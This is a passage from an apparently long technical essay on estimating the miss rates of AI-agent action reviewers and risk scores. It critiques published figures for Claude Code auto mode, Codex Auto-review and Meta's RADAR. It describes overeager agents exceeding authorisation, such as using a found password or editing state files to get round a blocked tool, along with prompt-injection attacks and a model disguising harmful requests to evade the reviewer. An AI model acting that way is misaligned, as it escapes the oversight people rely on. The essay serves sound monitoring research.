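Suppose the lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a stricter judge released 800 of another 1,000. To match the stricter judge, the analyst removes 100 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants. If 85 of the remaining 800 failed to appear for trial, the model's failure rate is 8.5% of all 1,000 defendants. If 110 of the 800 released by the stricter judge failed to appear, that judge's rate is 11%, so the model did better at the same release rate.

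Contraction works because it only removes people from the released group. When a model would detain someone the judge released, the records already show whether that person failed to appear, so the analyst never has to guess what a detained defendant would have done.

The comparison requires courts to assign defendants to judges more or less by chance, so that the most lenient judge's cases are like everyone else's. Judges must also differ enough in leniency, because contraction can't test release rates higher than the most lenient judge's. Ideally, one judge would release nearly everybody. The most lenient judge must also have decided many cases, and the method handles only yes-or-no outcomes.

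The result accurately describes the model only if all 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained are among the 200 that the model ranks riskiest. Otherwise it describes a mixture of judge and model, and credits the model with detentions that the judge may have based on facts missing from the model's data.

*The Selective Labels Problem* demonstrated contraction on real data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* reports that this earlier paper and a related study led by Jon Kleinberg found that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi later extended the approach to immigration detention, where people were assigned to prisons almost at random and release rates varied.

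*A Causal Approach for Selective Labels* uses cases from every decision-maker instead of relying on one lenient judge. It builds a statistical model of how people made past decisions, including the influence of unrecorded facts, and uses that model to fill in the missing outcomes. The results therefore depend on assumptions about the unrecorded facts.

### Lenient reviewers and thorough teams

An operator of AI agents can learn about blocked actions in a similar way. Suppose the operator assigns high-scored actions to reviewers at random. Reviewer A approves 980 of 1,000 actions, and 12 of those approved turn out to be harmful. Reviewer B approves 960 of another 1,000, and none do. Because A approves more, the operator sees the real outcomes of some actions of a kind that B would block.

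The operator could use contraction to test whether a new scorer should replace B. It would remove from A's 980 approved actions the 20 that the scorer ranks riskiest. If 3 of the 12 harmful actions remained, the scorer would have let through more harm than B at the same approval rate.

Comparing reviewers also narrows the range for the number of harmful actions. Of A's 1,000 actions, 12 are known to have been harmful, and the total could be as high as 32 if all 20 that A blocked would have done harm. For B's actions, the range is 0 to 40. Since the two sets of actions are comparable, apart from chance differences, the number must fall within both ranges, so it is between 12 and 32. At least 8 of B's 40 blocks were therefore false alarms. If every reviewer were as strict as B, reviewers would block 400 of the 10,000 high-scored actions, but at most 320 of those would be harmful. With 200 misses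 among the low-scored actions, the score's sensitivity would be at most 320 ÷ 520, or 62%.

For low-scored actions, the most useful comparison is with a strict team, one that reviews more of them than other teams do. Suppose such a team handles a random tenth of the operator's work. It reviews the 1,000 actions above the usual threshold, of which 40 are harmful, and the 900 just below it, of which 12 are harmful. The usual threshold would have missed those 12, so its sensitivity is at most 40 ÷ 52, or 77%. This limit is tighter than the 95% from incident tickets but still above the true 67%, because the team didn't review its other 8,100 low-scored actions, which contain 8 more harms. The count of 12 is also small, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 21.

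A team that investigates losses carefully can be just as informative. If it handles a tenth of the low-scored actions and traces 10 harms to them, the whole operation probably had at least 100 harmful low-scored actions, even if the other teams traced hardly any.

Actions may be hard to assign randomly to teams, because a payments team and a marketing team give their agents different work. Assigning review requests randomly to reviewers is easier, since an operator can shuffle the queue without removing any safeguard. But if a single AI model does all the reviewing by a fixed policy, there is little variation to learn from. And if every team uses the same review threshold, comparing reviewers can't reveal anything about actions that score below it, because no reviewer sees them.

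### When reviewers differ in more than leniency

Contraction assumes that decision-makers can be ranked on one scale from strict to lenient. Stevenson (2016) found a clear counterexample among bail magistrates, where the magistrate most lenient on shoplifting charges was the strictest on robbery, and the one most lenient on robbery was strict on drug possession. *Multi-Margin Selection in Leniency Designs* makes the general point that two decision-makers can have the same overall rate but treat different kinds of case differently, because they give weight to different facts.

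If the reviewer with the highest overall approval rate approves most deletions but hardly any payments, contraction would test a scorer on many risky deletions and few risky payments. The operator can reduce this problem by finding the most lenient reviewer for each kind of action. Stevenson similarly used differences within each magistrate's decisions as well as differences between magistrates.

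*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a heuristic and gives the comparison a more formal basis. It treats the assignment of a decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, which affects whether an outcome gets a label but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires three conditions:

- Decision-makers must differ in their decisions even on cases with the same recorded features.
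- The assignment must have nothing to do with the outcome or with unrecorded facts, once the recorded features are taken into account.
- The choice of decision-maker must affect the recorded label only through the decision to approve or refuse.

The last condition holds automatically in bail cases but can fail for AI agents, because one reviewer may routinely ask for a backup before a deletion and so change the resulting harm.

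Even with all three conditions, the data usually give only a range. For an exact answer with two reviewers, the formula is

share of actions that are harmful = (A's harmful approvals − B's harmful approvals) ÷ (A's approvals − B's approvals),

with each count taken as a share of that reviewer's actions. In the example this is 0.012 ÷ 0.02, or 60%, which is impossible, since at most 32 of A's 1,000 actions were harmful. If A approves everything that B would, 60% is the rate of harm among the 20 actions that A approves and B would block. The formula is valid for all 1,000 only if the reviewers' differences are unrelated to how dangerous an action is. Reviewers are more likely to differ over borderline actions, and the paper itself describes the assumptions for an exact answer as "overly strong".

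The paper also shows how to train a model on such data, whereas contraction only evaluates one. Where an exact answer is available, the training method weights each kind of case by how bad a wrong prediction would be. A case with an estimated 90% chance of harm gets a large weight, and one near 50% gets almost none. Where only a range is available, the method chooses the model that does best in the worst case within that range. An operator could retrain its scorer this way, as long as every kind of action has some chance of getting a label.

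### Using expert agreement as a label

If all reviewers block the same kind of action, comparing the reviewers can't show what would have happened if it had run. The operator could then use De-Arteaga and colleagues' remedy and treat the shared decision as the label. For example, if reviewers always block attempts to wipe a production database, the operator would count every such attempt as harmful.

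Usually only one person reviews each case, so there is no direct record of agreement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* estimates it in three stages:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions.
2. Where the model is nearly certain, use *influence functions*, which estimate how much each past decision affects a prediction, to see whose decisions the prediction depends on.
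3. If it depends on many experts, infer that they agree and use their decision as the label. Otherwise use the observed outcome.

The second stage matters when a call worker on the night shift handles most cases of one kind. A model might predict that worker's decisions perfectly, but it would have learned only one person's habits.

The method also helps when the recorded outcome is too narrow. Call workers at the child maltreatment hotline consistently treated some children as high-risk, but the recorded outcome, placement outside the home, didn't fully reflect the danger, perhaps because a less drastic intervention was enough. Models that also learned from the workers' agreement were significantly more precise on these cases. This shows that the models learned the workers' judgments, but it's weaker evidence that the children were at risk.

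The method fails when experts agree for a bad reason. They may share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and the paper acknowledges that the observed data alone can't show whether they do. It suggests comparing how the experts' consistent decisions affect different demographic groups, but doesn't present this check as conclusive. An operator's reviewers might all approve deletions from test databases because they believe those databases never hold customer data. If one did, treating the reviewers' agreement as a label would record a harmful deletion as harmless. Several AI reviewers built on the same language model could also agree because they all make the same mistake.

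For low-scored actions there is often no agreement to use, because no expert looked at them.

### Limiting how different the hidden cases can be

Sometimes an operator has labels for a few low-scored actions that people picked by hand. Inverse-probability weighting then assumes that labeled and unlabeled actions with the same recorded features are harmful equally often. Shen and colleagues note that such assumptions are hard to justify when labels depend on expert judgment and on facts missing from the data. The assumption-free range instead allows for the possibility that every unlabeled action is harmful.

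A *sensitivity model* lets the operator choose a position between the two. "Sensitivity" here means how much a conclusion depends on an assumption, not the sensitivity of a score. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses a model with one adjustable number, Γ (gamma), which limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between labeled and unlabeled cases with the same features. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p).

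If a share p of the labeled cases are harmful, the share of unlabeled cases that are harmful must lie between

p ÷ (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp ÷ (1 − p + Γp).

For example, if p is 0.5, the odds of harm are 1. With Γ = 2, the odds among unlabeled cases can be anywhere from 1/2 to 2, so their probability of harm is between 1/3 and 2/3. With Γ = 1, labeled and unlabeled cases have the same rate of harm, which is what weighting assumes. As Γ grows, the range of possible probabilities approaches 0 to 1.

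Suppose engineers pick 1,500 low-scored actions that worry them and find 9 harmful ones. The table applies the model to the other 88,500, ignoring chance variation and assuming that all low-scored actions have the same recorded features.

| Γ | Harmful low-scored actions | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 43% |
| 2 | 275 to 1,065 | 27% to 59% |
| 3 | 187 to 1,583 | 20% to 68% |
| 5 | 116 to 2,602 | 13% to 78% |

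The true figures are 200 harmful actions and a sensitivity of 67%. Because the engineers were good at choosing which actions to check, the actions they checked were harmful almost three times as often as the rest. An operator that set Γ at 2 would therefore rule out the true figures.

An operator can't determine the right Γ from the engineers' labels. Mansouri requires the user to set it from outside knowledge or additional outcomes. The operator can instead report how large Γ would have to be before a conclusion failed. Mansouri calls this the breakdown value when comparing two models. In the example, the claim that sensitivity is at least 25% holds until Γ reaches about 2.3. Readers can then judge whether the engineers' choices could have made that much difference.

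The model can also wrongly rule out rare harms. If the engineers found no harm among the labeled actions, the odds of harm there would be zero, and multiplying zero by any Γ gives zero, so the model would imply that no low-scored action was harmful. Mansouri warns that apparent certainty from a fitted model deserves scrutiny, and an operator should also allow for harms that its sample missed by chance.

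### Average loss in the worst cases

Mansouri uses this model to study *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss across a chosen worst share of all cases. The database migration in the earlier example had a 0.9% chance of a $100,000 loss and a 0.1% chance of a $1.1 million loss. Its CVaR is $40,000 for the worst 5% of cases, $200,000 for the worst 1% and $300,000 for the worst 0.5%. Unlike the worst plausible harm, CVaR changes gradually with the cut-off.

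Formally, if α is the share of cases left out, so that α = 0.95 for the worst 5%, then

CVaR = the smallest value, over all cut-offs η, of η + E[max(L − η, 0)] ÷ (1 − α).

The second term adds the average amount by which losses exceed the cut-off, scaled up to account for the size of the tail. In *Hidden Tails*, L measures a model's prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1, not the dollar cost of an action. A stakes estimate could have a small average error but a large CVaR if it was badly wrong about a few actions.

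Mansouri gives an example in which selective labels make it impossible to tell which of two models is better. Suppose all cases have the same features and 25% are labeled, half of those as harmful and half as harmless. Model f predicts that every case is harmless, and model g predicts that every case is harmful. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a correct one a loss of 0. Each model gets half of the labeled cases wrong, so their losses on those cases are equal. The table gives the CVaR for the worst half of all cases.

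| If every unlabeled case is | f, always "harmless" | g, always "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.25 | 1 |
| Harmful | 1 | 0.25 |

In the first row, model f is wrong on 12.5% of all cases. These errors make up a quarter of the worst half, which gives 0.25. Model g is wrong on 87.5% of all cases, so its worst half consists entirely of errors. The second row swaps the two models.

The example puts no limit on how many of the unlabeled cases are harmful. With Γ = 2, between 1/3 and 2/3 of them would be harmful, and both models would have a CVaR between 0.75 and 1. This range is narrower, but it still doesn't show which model is better.

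Mansouri also simulated the effect of adding more records. The range that allowed for both chance and missing labels had an average width of 0.614 with 1,000 records and 0.147 with 100,000. The part of that width due to missing labels stayed at 0.095.

To test the method on real data, Mansouri took loans whose repayment was known and hid more than half of the outcomes in 20 different ways. The true Γ was 3. With Γ set correctly, the estimated ranges contained the true CVaR in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials for each model and tail size. Allowing for variation in the data raised this to 19 or 20. Without that allowance, none of the ranges contained the true CVaR when Γ was set below 2.

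Mansouri then compared three models in pairs. With Γ = 3, the ranges for the worst 5% of cases ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left 23 undecided because they allowed for a difference between labeled and unlabeled cases. With Γ = 1, the method assumed that unlabeled cases resemble labeled ones. It ranked all 120 pairs across two tail sizes, but that assumption led it to get 16 wrong.

### Choosing which hidden outcomes to reveal

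If the range is too wide for a decision, the operator can look up some of the missing outcomes. Mansouri derives a rule for choosing them. For a given model, cut-off and tail size, the value of revealing a case is proportional to

(highest − lowest possible probability of harm) × (difference in excess loss between the two possible labels) ÷ cost of the label.

Excess loss is the part of the loss above the cut-off. The operator can calculate each case's value before seeing its label, and reveals the cases with the highest value first until the range is narrow enough.

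The second factor can make uncertain predictions the least useful to check. Mansouri measures loss by the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome. A prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whether the case is harmful or harmless, so the label can't change the estimate of the model's error. A prediction of 2% has a loss of 0.0004 if the case is harmless and 0.96 if it is harmful. A low-scored action is therefore most worth checking when a mistake about it would be large and the existing labels leave real doubt.

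On the loan data, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% when the same share was revealed at random. *Ambiguity* here is the gap between the lowest and highest values possible under Γ at a fixed cut-off, so reducing it by 61% doesn't mean the model became more accurate.

Mansouri also tried retraining the model after each batch of labels. With targeted labels, the ambiguity about the final model's CVaR fell from 0.097 to 0.035. The model trained on targeted labels had a lower average loss in the worst 5% of cases than the one trained on random labels (0.854 versus 0.868), but a higher average loss over all cases (0.1362 versus 0.1347). Both differences are small and come from one set of loans.

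A model can have low ambiguity and still predict poorly. A model that predicts 50% for everything has no ambiguity, because its loss is always 0.25, but that is nearly twice the average loss of the retrained models.

### Why random audits are still needed

The comparison between 61% and 16% leaves out the main advantage of a random sample, because Mansouri's calculation uses each new label only to settle its own case and keeps the original Γ limits for all the cases still hidden. Under this method, revealing 16% of the cases at random can remove only about 16% of the ambiguity.

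If the operator chose the audited cases at random, they are also evidence about the unaudited ones. In the running example, an audit of 1,500 low-scored actions covers only 1.7% of all low-scored actions. By Mansouri's rule, it would remove about 1.7% of the ambiguity if all the actions were equally valuable to check. If the 1,500 are a random sample, the audit narrows the range for sensitivity from 0.4%–95% to 43%–92%, without any assumption about Γ. Mansouri acknowledges that known randomisation can provide more information than the calculation uses, though a finite audit still leaves uncertainty due to chance.

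Targeted labels can't be scaled up in this way, because the operator chose those cases for being unusual. They also don't verify the choice of Γ, while a random sample of the unlabeled actions would show how much their rate of harm differs from that of the labeled ones. An operator can get much of the benefit of both targeted and random labeling from a stratified random audit that gives the actions most valuable to label a higher chance of selection.

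The Γ model can't be used if nobody has ever labeled an action below the threshold. It starts from the rate of harm among labeled cases with the same features, and a hard threshold leaves no such cases for low-scored actions. Mansouri's theory therefore requires overlap. Incident tickets can't replace the missing labels, because they identify only harmful actions. If the ticketed actions were the only labeled ones, the rate of harm among them would be 100%, and the model would imply that every other low-scored action was harmful too.

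Mansouri encountered this problem with 390,644 loan applications made to LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with known outcomes. Mansouri compared three models for predicting default. On the loans with known outcomes, one model had the lowest CVaR, at 0.661. When CVaR was estimated for all applicants with Γ = 1, the same model had the highest, at 0.813, compared with 0.733 and 0.805 for the others.

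However, 180,903 of the applications, or 46%, had a recorded credit score below 660, LendingClub's minimum, and none of them led to a loan. To include them, Mansouri had to extend a model fitted to issued loans to scores with no loans, and says the results depend on that extension. A larger Γ would widen the range around the extended predictions, but the loan records could not be used to check whether those predictions were a reasonable starting point.

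## What published validation figures for deployed systems show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each published figures on how well their systems separate dangerous actions from safe ones. In Claude Code auto mode and Codex Auto-review, fixed rules or a sandbox let most actions run, and an AI reviewer judges the rest. The published miss rates for these two systems measure the reviewer's mistakes, so they are little help in estimating harm from the low-scored actions that never reached the reviewer. Meta's figures for RADAR and Diff Risk Score come from incident records, which can include changes with any score.

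### Claude Code auto mode

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode's classifier checks all actions, including shell commands and web requests, except read-only tool calls and edits inside the project. Anthropic exempts project edits partly because people can review them later in version control.

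The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at greater length, but only about actions the first has flagged, so the first acts as a crude stakes estimate and the second as a reviewer. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
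| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An *overeager* action goes beyond what the user authorised in order to finish the task, as when an agent uses a password it happened to find.

The false positive rate of 0.4% is about 40 calls in 10,000, enough for a fairly precise estimate. But Anthropic doesn't say how it established that the calls were benign, or whether the 10,000 include calls that skip the classifier. If it treated every call as benign, any dangerous call that the classifier allowed would count as a correct decision.

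The 17% is much less certain. If it means nine misses in 52 actions, the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is harder to interpret, because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4, which isn't a whole number of actions. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but it may have averaged several runs, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same action. If the 17% is also an average, nine misses is only an approximation.

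More than half of the misses happened because the second stage allowed an action that the first had flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's history.

The two error rates aren't enough to calculate how many dangerous actions get through in practice, because that also depends on how common dangerous actions are. A 17% miss rate lets through about 2 dangerous actions in every 10,000 classified if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, and 17 if 1 in 100 is.

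### Why unnoticed harms are missing from the 52

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the 17% is the miss rate for dangerous actions that people noticed. The rate for all dangerous actions would be higher if the classifier is also more likely to miss the ones that people overlook.

Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives some evidence that they are. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands planted in the testers' sessions. The published totals imply this breakdown.

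| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, or 11%. Among the 143 that testers refused, it missed 6, or 4%. An evaluator who built a test set from the commands they refused would have underestimated auto mode's miss rate by more than half.

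The bias in the set of 52 could be smaller or larger than this. Anthropic's employees were doing their own work, and the set also includes actions that people flagged later. The experiment may also provide less evidence than its size suggests, because Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used. Its overall result of 89% applies to "clearly dangerous" commands, which are probably easier to recognise than the borderline commands a real agent issues.

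Anthropic used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and to decide what information the classifier should see, which further weakens them as a test. A system usually does better on cases that influenced its design than on new ones.

Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number." It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. It recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

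### Later evidence on auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of real sessions from May and June. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

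This comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, so it isn't a random audit. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. The same percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups may do different work. Both percentages also exclude any kind of harm that the pipeline misses entirely.

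Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier is unlikely to have merely learned the examples. But Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

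Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured how often instructions hidden in the content agents read could hijack them. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop. The result is therefore very weak evidence about the classifier, though it is good evidence that the whole system resists those attacks.

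The best evidence about actions that skip the classifier comes from outside Anthropic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks designed so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous ones (95% interval 74% to 87%).

Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were edits inside the project, which the classifier never saw. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it judged. Together with the overall miss rate, this implies that about 36% of all dangerous actions were project edits. Project edits were therefore dangerous about as often as the actions the classifier judged, so the rule exempting them picked out safe actions no better than chance. For example, when the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents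 often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state.

Ji and colleagues say their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads were different. Ambiguous tasks are probably much rarer in ordinary use, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since the test in April 2026. The gap shows how much a miss rate depends on the cases tested.

### Codex Auto-review

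By default, an agent in the Codex sandbox can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond these limits. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues use as an illustration, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

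OpenAI reports an approval rate of 99.1% for the requests that Auto-review judges and 99.93% for all actions. These figures measure how rarely the system interrupts work. The 99.93% figure counts every action inside the sandbox as approved, although nobody checked whether any of them did harm. For the 99.1% figure, OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes approve commands without understanding them, so a request that both the user and Auto-review wrongly approved would count as a success.

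OpenAI measured safety on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases, which contained hidden instructions meant to take over the agent.

The 99.3% covers only three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Broadening the definition of dangerous to include destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the figure by about nine percentage points, to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That is a reasonable defence of the reviewer, but it means some of the labels were doubtful.

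Auto-review also caught 96.1% of the harmful runs in the MonitoringBench test, where a run counts as caught if Auto-review would reject any action in it. This standard is easier to meet than rejecting the harmful action itself, because wrongly rejecting a harmless action also counts. If Auto-review wrongly rejects 0.9% of harmless requests, a run with 20 harmless requests has a 17% chance of at least one wrongful rejection.

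Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of synthetic cases, so readers can't calculate the margin of error for the 90.3% recall. If it came from 28 denials in 31 cases, the 95% interval would be about 75% to 97%. With 1,000 cases, the interval would be 88% to 92%.

Trajectory Labs also tested Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer appeared to stop many attacks here. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

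OpenAI warns in its documentation that Auto-review does not deterministically guarantee security. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review would not check its actions.

### What synthetic cases can replace

Synthetic cases solve the labeling problem for the harms they cover, because their designers know which actions are dangerous and don't have to wait for damage or rely on a reviewer to notice it. Designers can also include harms too rare or too serious to study in real use, and compare two versions of a classifier on identical cases.

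They can't supply the mix of harms that occurs in real use. Suppose harmful actions fall into several kinds. Let wₖ be the share of real harmful actions that are of kind k, and rₖ the share of that kind that the system sends to review and stops. Then

share of all harmful actions stopped = Σ wₖ × rₖ.

Synthetic tests can estimate rₖ for each kind the designers thought of, but wₖ has to come from real actions. In Codex, Auto-review doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so its rate there is zero. If its rate for harmful actions outside the sandbox is 90.3%, the system stops 81% of all harmful actions when 10% of them happen inside the sandbox, and 54% when 40% do. OpenAI's published figures don't include the share that happens inside the sandbox.

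Synthetic cases may also be unrealistic, and capable models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Lim and Neo (2026) reduce this problem in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* by starting from real coding sessions. They cut a session partway through, then have a model write the next user messages and tool results to create a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file.

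A judge model compared these transcripts with other real sessions and picked the continued one as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time and fully invented ones 29%. The comparison used only ten original sessions, but it suggests that a real beginning makes a transcript much more realistic.

Realistic cases still don't show how common each situation is. In Lim and Neo's tests, the share of sessions with the unwanted behaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, mostly depending on the scenario, so an average across scenarios would largely depend on which ones the designers chose. Lim and Neo point out that developers find real overeager actions by monitoring private traffic, which independent researchers can't see.

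Cursor combines real and synthetic cases. Gomes and McPeak describe 6,122 labeled rows, which came from about 12 hours of internal sessions after the team removed duplicates of common actions. Removing duplicates reduces the labeling work but discards how often each action occurs, so an error rate across the rows isn't the error rate in use unless the team weights each row by how often its action occurred. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but it hasn't published a miss rate with that figure.

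### The Diff Risk Score

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained Meta's Diff Risk Score on 855,282 code changes from January 2022 to May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused serious incidents. They tested it on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. Testing on later changes is closer to real use than testing on a random sample from the training period, because the model can't learn from changes made after the ones it scores.

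The table gives the share of incidents caused by the changes that each model ranked riskiest. The last column gives the results of a further test on 160 incidents in another part of Meta.

| Share of changes flagged | Older regression model | Fine-tuned language model | Language model, second organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 88.8% |

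These figures are closer to true sensitivity than those for auto mode or Auto-review, because an incident caused by a low-scored change counts as a miss. Experts at Meta identify the cause of each incident by hand, which should be more accurate than an automatic method like SZZ. There are also enough incidents for a useful estimate, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 48% for the 42.3% figure.

Adams and colleagues later gave an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of incidents, which is well above that range. Meta may have improved the model since 2023, but Adams and colleagues don't describe a test behind the 60% figure.

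The test leaves out any incidents that the score helped prevent. Meta was using the older model to hold back risky changes during code freezes, when it limits releases, such as over holidays. If engineers made flagged changes safer or withdrew them, the incidents those changes would have caused are missing from the records. The older model would then look worse than it was, for the same reason that an exact copy of Stripe's first fraud model would have looked useless.

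The labels also include only serious incidents that someone noticed and traced to a code change. Abreu and colleagues warn that the model may get worse over time and need retraining. This warning matters for AI agents because the test data come from before agents accounted for most of the growth in Meta's code.

Meta reports that the score let developers make more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period in 2024 "with minimal production impact", but doesn't say how many incidents those changes caused. 10,000 changes would cause about 17 incidents at the average rate in the 2023 test, and about 4 at the rate for the safer half of changes. Without a count, readers can't tell whether the actual number was lower than either estimate.

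### RADAR

RADAR uses the Diff Risk Score to help decide which code changes can go live without a human reviewer. Most changes written by bots must pass three checks:

- Fixed rules exclude some code entirely, including open-source code and code that needs additional reviews.
- The risk score must be below a threshold. Trusted sources can use the safest 50% of changes, and others only the safest 20%.
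- A language model must find that every part of the change is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Some automatic edits skip the last two checks because staff have approved the whole procedure in advance. For changes written by people, the default threshold allows only the safest 5%.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's code. Reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

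RADAR could produce a gap of this kind just by selecting easy changes. In the 2023 test of the Diff Risk Score, the riskier half of changes caused 88.5% of incidents and the safer half 11.5%, a difference of about a factor of eight, even though both halves went through Meta's ordinary process. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and selects simple edits, which could plausibly widen the gap to a factor of fifty. A fair comparison would match RADAR's changes with similar ones that human reviewers handled.

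In Meta's case, experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If they were right, skipping human review did no measurable harm. But the experts were judging what a reviewer would have done, and they already knew what had happened. Adams and colleagues also don't report how many incidents there were.

A rough calculation suggests that the 535,290 reviewed changes caused few incidents. If other changes caused incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among the reviewed changes. With a count that small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1/84 to 1/32 given chance variation alone.

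Adams and colleagues calculate revert and incident rates per reviewed change, but RADAR landed only 62% of the changes it reviewed. If all the reverts and incidents came from that 62%, the revert rate per landed change would be about half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first. The true adjustment could be smaller, because people may have landed some of the remaining 38%, and the comparison group may also include changes that never landed.

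### The 60-day record and the relaxed threshold

Many of the bot changes come from *runbooks*, standard instructions for how an AI agent should make one type of change. Before RADAR can land a runbook's changes, the runbook must have had no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed changes over the previous 60 days. Meta blocks some runbooks permanently after an incident.

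This requirement uses outcomes, so it can catch a runbook that causes trouble even though each of its changes gets a low risk score. It also makes RADAR's record look better than that of an unselected group, because runbooks with bad results drop out.

A clean record is weak evidence when incidents are rare. A runbook that causes incidents three times as often as the 2023 average would still have about a 22% chance of landing 300 changes without an incident. Adams and colleagues don't give the required minimum, so it's hard to know how much a clean record proves. Sixty days is also too short to catch harms that surface slowly.

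During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The share of eligible changes that RADAR approved reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold increased automation "without degrading safety", but they don't compare incident rates before and after it took effect. The overall ratios they give, one third and one fiftieth, cover the entire rollout.

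An overall ratio can stay low even if the incident rate rises sharply under a new threshold. Suppose RADAR reviewed 300,000 changes under the old threshold, with 2 incidents per 100,000, and the other 235,290 under the new one, with 5 per 100,000. There would be about 18 incidents in total, and the overall ratio would still be one fiftieth, although the incident rate was 2.5 times as high under the new threshold. To test the new threshold, Meta would have to report incidents separately for the changes that only the new threshold allowed.

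Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, that eligibility rules and the types of change shifted during the rollout, and that other changes may have coincided with the new threshold. They also warn that people may fix a problem without recording an incident, revert a change as a precaution, or blame the wrong change when several land close together.

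Meta could settle part of the question by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers, much as it randomly assigned extra review to its riskiest changes. Incidents are so rare that the trial would have to be large. If RADAR's changes cause about 3.4 incidents per 100,000, Meta would need about 1.4 million changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that human review halves the rate. RADAR has reviewed 25,000 changes in a day, and at that rate Meta could fill both groups in about four months, but the human reviews would take a lot of staff time. Reverts are more common, so measuring them would give an answer sooner.

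### The missing random audit

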